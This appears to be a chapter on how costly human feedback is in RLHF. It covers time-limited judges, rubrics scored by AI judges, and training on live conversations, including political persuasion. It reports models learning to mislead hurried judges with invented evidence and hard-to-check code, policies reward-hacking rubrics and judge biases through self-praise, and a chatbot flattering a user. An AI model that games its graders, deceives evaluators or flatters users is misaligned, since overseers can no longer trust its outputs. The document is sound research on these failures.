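The researchers hired 35 people to judge the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes per question, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers paid judges more for correct judgements.

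Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

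| Before and after training | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs that judges approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that discusses the experiment, reports a 1.8-point fall in correctness alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval. The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. If the students' errors were random, the information in each of their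 judgements fell from about 0.10 bits to 0.005, so nine minutes of work yielded about a twentieth as much information as before.

After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of. The original model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

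Later work casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classed 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding good.

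Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, gave both models the full passages, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign of overoptimization. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward model's score still did not rise at the expense of correctness. So the missing text explains why the policy failed to learn, but it may not explain all of the original result. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

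The original finding that human judges given three minutes accept many well-argued wrong answers still stands, but the claim that standard training makes models produce more of them is now much weaker. The flawed setup may still show where shorter and shorter time limits would lead, because a reward model that never sees the passage is like a rater with no time to read it at all. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and they note that companies have already seen it in products trained on users' ratings. For example, Lambert reports that after the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier, the model told a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

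Judges who are short of time can get help from a second model that looks for faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people spotted about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred a model's critiques of faulty code to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

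A third approach has two models argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on questions from the same reading dataset. People who could not read the passage chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But these judges had no time limit, and a debate or critique gives judges more text to read. Wen and colleagues also point out that most research on such help, except that of Saunders and colleagues, has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

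### Paid judging in 2026

Companies now buy expert judgement on a large scale. In a February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold cites a PitchBook analyst's estimate that the market was worth at least $17 billion. The best-known supplier is Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks for AI companies' models and grade the models' answers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that it paid out more than $1 million a day. By August the company's figure was over $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

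Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor's website gives average pay of $111 an hour. The company advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while its summary of data from job sites puts the average for all AI trainers at $31. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) described recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work are available at that pay.

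If Mercor's figures are right, $4 million a day buys about 36,000 hours of work, or a little over an hour per contractor. That would be enough for about a million comparisons a day at two minutes each. But much of the work is slower. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and each task took several hours. At three hours a task, 36,000 hours would yield 12,000 tasks across all the professions Mercor covers.

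Foody says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, and pay has not risen for everyone. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies like Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. Specialists with rare skills can apparently ask for more, while people with common skills have to accept less.

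Many complaints are about time. A contractor whom the Turkish news site bianet calls Victoria said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she earned nothing for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile the number of workers on the project tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She spent much of those two weeks refreshing the screen. She left after a little over two months, as much because of the unpaid waiting as the judging itself.

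Others work for longer than they can concentrate. The blog Almost Social (2026) quotes an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine in which workers, told one evening that tasks were coming, asked whether they would be able to sleep and then swapped tips for staying awake. 科技迷M describes a woman who lost one project without warning after two days of work. When she was offered another on a Sunday evening, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. These accounts come from a few people, mostly anonymous, and don't show how common such conditions are. Another of bianet's interviewees had two years of steady work with the Russian company Yandex before his project ended without notice. In April 2026 Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time.

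None of these reports measured how the conditions affect the quality of the judgements, though one effect is already known. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise the AI's work, so a developer who pays for human judgement may get AI judgement instead. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this.

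Experts can also run out of hard questions while they are still willing to work. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for another supplier, Surge AI, told a reporter that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Some fuzzy objectives are difficult because people disagree about them. Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, and found that people have different ideas of what is funny. Foody told Gold that his answer is to recruit experts who know the humour of each region, which would mean finding separate judges for every audience.

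## Written criteria and AI judges in place of human raters

A physician can write down what a good answer about headaches contains and leave the marking to an *AI judge*, a language model that evaluates attempts in place of a human rater. An hour spent comparing answers produces a few dozen judgements of existing answers, whereas an AI judge can apply criteria written in that hour to every answer the policy writes from then on. The value of this approach depends on how well the judge applies the criteria and how much of the physician's judgement they contain.

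### From human labels to AI labels

The simplest version keeps the usual training loop and replaces only the person who compares. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it at Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote 16 short principles about harm. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times over. A second model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The next stage used comparisons:

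1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a provocative prompt.
2. The AI judge receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
3. The judge's probabilities of replying "A" or "B" become the label. If they are 0.45 and 0.15, rescaling turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. In the cross-entropy loss, μ is then 0.75, where a human choice would make it 1, 0 or ½.
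4. Training fits a reward model to these labels and the policy to the reward model, as with human comparisons.

The judge labelled 182,831 pairs in this way, and people supplied none of the labels about harm. The reward model still learned what was helpful from 135,296 human comparisons, and crowdworkers made about 18,000 more to test the results. At a given level of helpfulness, the crowdworkers found the new chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm.

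Earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers, so a chatbot trained on their choices often refused to discuss anything controversial. Changing this took a few new sentences in the principles, rather than the new set of comparisons that human labels would have required. The new method could also be overoptimized, and after too much training the chatbot scolded people or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewording the principles seemed to help, but someone first had to read the replies and notice the problem.

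Bai and colleagues did not compare AI labels with human ones on equal terms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did, using Google's PaLM 2 models as both judge and policy. People then evaluated the trained policies:

| | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
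| Replies rated harmless (64% before training) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be chance. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI judge chose the same summary as a human rater 78 per cent of the time, while two human raters agreed 73 to 77 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater had been confident. The judge agreed with people about 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness.

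A much weaker judge did nearly as well. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63 per cent of summaries, yet people preferred the policy trained with it over the starting model 68 per cent of the time. Its random mistakes presumably averaged out, as people's do. But AI judges, especially small ones, also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

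They also tried replacing the reward model with the small judge, which scored every new answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model 60 per cent of the time. A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on, whereas the judge assesses the current answers directly. Lambert describes how developers first used AI judges to label pairs, then to test models and, more recently, to apply criteria written for particular prompts.

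### A weighted checklist as the reward

General principles give little guidance on what a good answer to a specific medical question contains. In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually with weights. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, experts wrote criteria that each cover one aspect of the answer and can be marked true or false. Each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Requirements without which an answer fails have weights of 8 or more, and faults have negative weights. Independent experts agreed with 93.9 per cent of the finished criteria.

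Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. A physician might write these four criteria, and an AI judge might mark two answers as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when a headache needs urgent care | 8 | No | Yes |
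| Tells her to stop taking warfarin | −7 | No | Yes |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives the usual way to turn the marks into a reward. The reward is the sum of the weights for good things present and bad things absent, divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Answer A gets (10 + 5 + 7) / 30 = 0.73 and answer B gets (10 + 5 + 8) / 30 = 0.77, so training would favour B, which tells a patient to stop a drug she needs. Changing the last weight from −7 to −10 reverses the order, to 0.76 for A and 0.70 for B, and the physician has to foresee such trade-offs.

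HealthBench, a test of models that OpenAI published in 2025, showed that experts could write rubrics on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of criteria at about 48,000, or roughly ten per conversation. An AI judge does the marking. According to the survey, average scores are good but drop by about a third in the worst case, and models remain unreliable in emergencies.

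AI judges now apply such criteria about as consistently as experts do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared grades from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with those people had given to the same medical and scientific answers. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, where 100 is a perfect match. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and PRBench.

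Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics for training as well as testing. GPT-4o used reference answers to write an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. A policy with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the criteria's weights. The policy trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than one trained on the same judge's marks without criteria.

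They also compared ways of supplying the reward, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others:

| How the policy was trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's marks, no criteria | 23.9% |
| AI judge's marks, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
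| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written by a model worked as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model had a good reference answer to work from, so some of the expert work had moved from the criteria to the reference answers. The main medical result also has a weakness, because GPT-4o-mini scored the policies both during training and at the end, and some of the gain may be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini.

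Results from 2026 show moderate gains on tasks without checkable answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, while its score on a general writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which scoring closed questions with programs and open ones with rubrics worked better than using either kind of reward alone.

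### How policies exploit a checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested how much of a rising rubric score is real. They trained policies with two different judges and used the three leading models as a reference panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run, agreed on 92 per cent of both. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share all three panel models rejected:

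| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, about two thirds of the new medical credits were false by the end of training. The judge's score for the policy kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. These results strengthen the earlier doubt about *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used the same judge.

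Both judges made similar mistakes. In 36 per cent of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. PRBench's rule of one aspect per criterion should reduce these errors. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer did not say. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. For the woman on warfarin, the judge might credit an answer for explaining when to seek urgent care when it says only that some headaches are serious.

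The stronger judge reduced these errors but did not fix a problem in the rubrics. When the panel models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

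Criteria that rewarded answers for including particular content carried 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried under 9 per cent. For the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, the split was 76 per cent to 22. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that also makes a false statement loses no marks.

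The panel consisted of models, so its choices don't show directly what people would prefer. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each policy only once. But the tendency of AI judges to often rate long answers higher can't explain why this panel chose the shorter originals.

### Biases in the judge

Features such as length, flattery, confident claims of success and particular kinds of formatting can raise an AI judge's marks without improving the answer. In ordinary training, these biases are mixed together and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases to a judge one at a time. The policy received a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and the researchers separately tracked the score without the bonus.

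In six of eight experiments, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the underlying score stalled or fell. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 training steps, for a set format after 301, and for self-praise after 478. Early in training, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so training towards better answers probably also made the words more common. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, which would have delayed the policy's discovery of that bonus.

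Learning to praise itself for the bonus made the policy less capable. It scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The experiment shows that a judge's bias can cause this kind of damage, but the bonus was large and artificial, so the result doesn't measure how strong the biases of real judges are.

AI judges may also favour answers from their own family of models. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting mark answers from three models, then measured how far AI judges' marks differed from the experts' for each model. Letting a judge reason for longer generally brought its marks closer to the experts' but also increased its favouritism. The favouritism can be larger when one model also writes the criteria. In a research benchmark that Wang, Jung and colleagues criticise,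 Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, and scored more than 97 per cent of the maximum. With human-written criteria and a carefully chosen judge, they kept the difference in bias between the three models to one percentage point, and a full run of their test cost $12.

Two remedies need no extra human time, though neither can supply a criterion that nobody has written. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, with the same part hidden for every answer to a prompt, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop training by having the policy write some answers with the rubric in view, then comparing how likely it is to write them with and without the rubric. The gap between these likelihoods shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four of their main runs,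 the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

### What experts cannot put into words

A second expert can often spot a criterion that the first one forgot, but a criterion that no expert knows how to express is harder to add. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such *tacit knowledge* in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an editor may recognise a gripping story immediately but give reasons that apply equally well to many dull ones.

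Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made by voting for jokes, accepting papers, merging code or buying books. They then built three kinds of predictor. The first used programs, which might count how many failing tests a code change fixes. The second added written criteria, applied by a language model. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes, and its lead over the second estimates how much the written criteria miss.

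The result would mean little if the researchers had overlooked good criteria. They searched with four automated methods and used *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how many criteria they had missed. If a new search finds mostly criteria that earlier searches already found, few are probably left.

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the preference that the full model could predict. In fiction, humour and peer review they captured 61 to 85 per cent, although the paper elsewhere calls humour highly articulable. These are averages, and on some coding and mathematics tasks the gap between the written criteria and the full model exceeded 25 per cent. The gap was widest for votes by large communities and tended to grow with the number of people judging. Emphasising written criteria more also made models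 lose some of the preference that the criteria did not express.

Votes partly reflect things such as the time of posting, and although Spangher and colleagues tried to remove those effects from the data, they don't claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge. Even so, the full model's lead came from human judgements, so a policy can learn things from human comparisons that a rubric leaves out.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that no amount of writing could close the gap, because separate if-then rules cannot represent skills in which many things vary continuously together. This argument is good against scoring programs but weaker against rubrics, because an AI judge can interpret a short criterion such as "the explanation suits a worried patient" using what it has learned about explanations and worried people.

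*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) takes a more hopeful view, proposing that models can infer unspoken expertise from experts' actions, then write it out as steps for novices, so experts wouldn't have to explain it themselves. But the criteria in Spangher and colleagues' study came from a similar search through people's decisions, and a gap remained.

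### The hours that remain

The experts in *ProfBench* spent 10 to 20 hours on each prompt. They wrote the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then marked three answers. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41 per cent of the criteria. At 15 hours each, 1,000 such prompts would take 15,000 hours, the same as the earlier estimate for 10,000 comparisons of legal memos. Writing every rubric by hand might therefore save no time over comparing answers for a single training run on long professional work.

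The advantage is that the AI judge can apply the criteria far more often than people could. If the policy writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and goes through the prompts five times, the judge marks 80,000 answers. With 30 criteria per prompt, that is 2.4 million checks. In *Exposía* (2026), a collection of student research proposals with detailed marks, grading one proposal by its criteria typically took one to two hours. At that rate, marking the 80,000 answers would take decades of human work.

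Experts can also save time by correcting draft criteria. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models drafted the criteria, experts rewrote and weighted them, at least one other expert reviewed each set, and senior experts spot-checked about 30 per cent of the tasks. In *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts helped review 32,274 criteria for office work and recommended 3,842 changes, about one for every eight criteria. Some projects manage with a small team, such as the six experts who wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), which covers travel planning and research writing.

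The estimate below is for training a policy on 1,000 prompts that call for long professional answers. It assumes that one expert spends an hour correcting each drafted rubric and a second expert spends half an hour reviewing it. Two experts each mark 200 answers to check the AI judge, taking an hour per answer. Twice during training, experts spend 300 hours reading new answers and amending the criteria.

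| Work | Experts write the rubrics | Models draft, experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and correcting criteria | 15,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Checking the AI judge | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Renewing the criteria twice | 600 hours | 600 hours |
| Total | 16,000 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $1.6 million | $250,000 |

The second column assumes that reference answers already exist. Writing them could add several hours per prompt, and the HealthBench experiment suggests that drafts made without them are worse. A later training run could reuse most of the criteria, which would spread the writing time over more runs.

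Checking and renewing account for 40 per cent of the hours in the second column, and better drafting would not reduce them much, because people do this work to find what the models have missed. Each renewal takes less time than collecting new comparisons, since the expert may need to change only a sentence or a weight. But someone has to read enough of the new answers to discover, for example, that the policy has started producing answers that advise patients to stop taking their warfarin.

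## Tasks in which a person takes part in every attempt

Tutoring, selling, negotiating and counselling are *interactive tasks*, in which the policy deals with a live person whose responses are part of the attempt. These tasks take judging time, as any fuzzy objective does, and they also take participation time from the pupil, customer or client. Rubrics and AI judges reduce only the judging time. An AI judge can mark the transcript of a maths lesson in seconds, but a pupil first has to sit through the lesson.

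### What a reward model cannot supply

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a conversation with a customer in the terms of reinforcement learning. The customer sends a message x₁, the policy replies with a₁, the customer answers with x₂, and so on. When the policy chooses its reply a_t, its situation is the whole conversation so far, s_t = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, x_t). Training then needs two things from outside the policy:

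- R(s_t, a_t), the reward for a reply;
- P(x_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the probability of each message that might come back.

In Breakout, the game program supplies both R and P, because it keeps the score and works out where the ball goes after each move. The 2017 researchers hid the score and learned R from people's choices, but still used the program to supply P for as many hours as the policy needed to practice. In a sales call, the customer supplies P. A reward model can replace the score, but it can't produce the customer's next answer, so a developer needs either a person or a *user simulator*, a model that plays the person's part.

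Interactive tasks therefore again require a person to be present while the policy practises. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the backflip policy practised alone for about 70 hours, but a policy learning to negotiate would need a person to negotiate with for all 70 hours.

### The arithmetic of conversation hours

The simulated robots of 2017 learned from 700 comparisons, which at four seconds each take 47 minutes. Suppose that each comparison is instead between two 15-minute conversations. If people compare M pairs, each conversation lasts L hours, and the policy has U further practice conversations that nobody judges, then

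participation time = L × (2M + U).

| Conversations that people take part in | Number | Participation time | Pay at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 700 comparisons | 1,400 | 350 hours | $7,000 |
| For 200,000 comparisons | 400,000 | 100,000 hours | $2 million |
| For practice alone | 1 million | 250,000 hours | $5 million |

Judging the conversations adds to the time spent holding them. A 15-minute spoken conversation contains about 2,250 words, which takes nine minutes to read, so reading both conversations in each of the 700 pairs would take 210 hours. An AI judge could do this instead, or the participants could rate their own conversations in a few seconds.

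The table assumes that every conversation lasts 15 minutes, involves a paid person, and appears in only one comparison. Five-minute conversations would cut the hours to a third, and hour-long ones would quadruple them. Using each conversation in several comparisons would also reduce the hours, but overlapping comparisons give less new information than separate ones, as the InstructGPT rankings showed.

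U matters far more than any of these. The first two rows set it to zero, which means that people judge every conversation the policy has in training. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1 per cent of what the policies did. At that ratio, 1,400 judged conversations would come with at least 138,600 unjudged ones, and participation time would rise from 350 hours to at least 35,000.

A language model can already hold a conversation, so it should need fewer attempts than a policy that starts by moving at random, but recent methods still use many. At 16 attempts per comparison, Google DeepMind's 2026 algorithm would need at least 320,000 conversations to get 20,000 comparisons, which would take at least 80,000 hours.

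A large AI company could pay for the attempts in any row of the table. The cost is harder to meet when an attempt is longer than one conversation. If each attempt is a ten-hour course of lessons, a million attempts take 10 million hours and cost $200 million at the same hourly pay. There may also be too few suitable people. Almost any adult can play a customer, but there are far fewer 11-year-olds who can't yet add fractions.

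### What else changes when the other party is a person

A computer can repeatedly reset a game to exactly the same position. Current training methods rely on this kind of repetition. GRPO, for example, compares several answers to the same prompt. A policy can write eight explanations of fractions for one pupil, but the pupil can hear only one of them first. That explanation teaches or confuses the pupil, and the effect can't be undone. Testing each of the other seven as a first explanation takes seven more pupils, all different from the first.

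DPO's shortcut also fails here. The term Z(x), which is hard to compute, cancels only because both answers respond to the same prompt, and two conversations stop sharing a prompt as soon as the two people reply differently.

People may also want different things. Stefan Riezler, writing for Heidelberg University, points out that a sentence has many correct translations and that people judge them differently depending on taste and context. Customers judge conversations differently too. One finds a brisk call excellent service and another finds it rude, so pooling their ratings causes the same problem as pooling ratings of blunt and gentle answers. Someone comparing two transcripts may also prefer one because its customer was easier to deal with.

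Learning by trial and error requires *exploration*, which means sometimes trying a reply that does not look like the best one. In Breakout, a failed attempt loses a ball. Riezler notes that exploring with people means showing them inferior results, which he considers prohibitive for commercial systems. Companies therefore tend to give every user the reply that their system currently rates highest, so their records contain nothing about the alternatives. If a sales agent always offers free delivery, no amount of data will show how many customers would have bought without it. Exploration may also do harm that no later update can repair, for example when a counselling policy tries a dismissive reply on someone in distress.

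Riezler also describes a way to save judging time. A translation service can count it as a good sign if the user copies or shares the translation unchanged, and as a bad sign if the user edits it. The user does nothing extra, but the service still gets feedback only on the one translation it displayed.

Finally, the result may come late. A tutor's success shows in an exam next term, and a counsellor's in how the client is doing next year. If each of the Google DeepMind algorithm's 313 rounds took a month to produce results, training would take 26 years, however many people took part at once. The developer can update less often, in a few large batches, or can train on something available immediately, such as how many questions the pupil gets right at the end of the lesson, but a policy trained on that score may learn to drill the pupil on exactly those questions. Late results are also hard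 to learn from because one exam mark is the only feedback on hundreds of separate replies.

### A telephone system that learned from its callers

Researchers trained dialogue systems on live people years before ChatGPT. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) worked on a telephone service that gave information about roughly 150 restaurants in Cambridge. They paid people recruited online to call it with a set task, such as finding an expensive restaurant that serves English food and getting its address and phone number. The policy chose among 20 actions, and templates turned each action into a sentence. A successful call earned 20 points, minus one for each turn it took.

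The system learned whether a call had succeeded by asking the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answers were unreliable because some callers forgot to ask for the address but still reported success, and others answered carelessly. The researchers add that users outside an experiment often won't stay on the line to answer.

They therefore trained a reward model to predict from the record of a call whether the caller would rate it a success. The model allowed for mistakes in the callers' ratings. After an initial period, the system asked for a rating only when the predicted chance of success was between 15 and 85 per cent. Otherwise it trained on the model's prediction. Over 850 calls, it used about 150 ratings. Between the 500th and the 850th call, callers rated 90.9 per cent of its calls successful, compared with 87.1 per cent for a system that asked every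 caller and treated every answer as correct.

So the reward model saved more than four fifths of the ratings and slightly improved the policy, but a person still took part in all 850 calls. The model also relied on a way of summarising calls that Su and colleagues had derived from 8,565 earlier calls by paid users. Among the calls for which it requested no rating, it counted as successes about half of those that callers considered failures. This did little harm because only about one in ten of those calls failed.

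The 850 calls are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of conversations in the table above, but the policy had only 20 actions to choose from, and its learning algorithm was designed to learn from few examples. The goal could also almost be checked automatically, since a program that knew the caller's task could tell whether the system had given the address. A chatbot has much more to learn, because it can write anything and nobody has specified its users' aims.

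### Training on measured changes of opinion

In the largest experiment of this kind, researchers trained language models to change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 76,977 British adults. Most participants had a text conversation with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group, most of whom chatted with a model about something else, such as cats or phones.

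Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A conversation with the model moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The researchers then built a reward model from 56,283 of these conversations. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive each whole conversation would be from its first turn, its first two turns, and so on. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message and how the participant would rate the conversation. In the later studies, the model talking to the participant wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one to send.

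| Models | Change of opinion without the reward model | Added by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two open Llama models | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Commercial models (versions of GPT and Grok) | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

The reward model made the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations helped much less, adding 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose between.

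At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At $20 an hour, that would be about $170,000, which a company or even a research group could easily afford. Such experiments can also be repeated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports another 18,978 conversations, collected to compare AI systems with human persuaders.

The number was low because the method is a form of best-of-n. The reward model chose among replies, and nobody used reinforcement learning to change the model that wrote them, so there were no practice conversations and U was zero. The study shows that developers can collect enough live conversations to train a useful reward model, but not how many more a policy would need if it had to practise on people, or how much further that practice would improve it.

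The standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues report imply that, among people who start with the same opinion and talk to the same system, final opinions have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If a developer compares one conversation that used the reward model with one that didn't, and the true difference is 2.32 points, the better system will produce the larger change of opinion only 54 per cent of the time. By the formula used earlier for rater errors, that comparison provides about 0.005 bits, a hundredth as much as a comparison of two video clips.

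Averaging over many people solves this, but it takes many hours of their time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 2.32 points, a developer needs about 1,300 conversations, or 200 hours of participation. For a gain of 0.63 points, the developer needs about 18,000 conversations, or 2,700 hours. Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the time needed to detect it, so testing on live people takes more of their time as a system gets better and its remaining gains get smaller.

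Differences between people mattered little here, so a developer could pool their responses and use one reward model for thousands of strangers. Giving the models information about each participant, such as age, party and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. But the researchers had decided what counted as success and measured it on the same scale for everyone. Pupils and counselling clients have their own aims, so this result may not apply to them.

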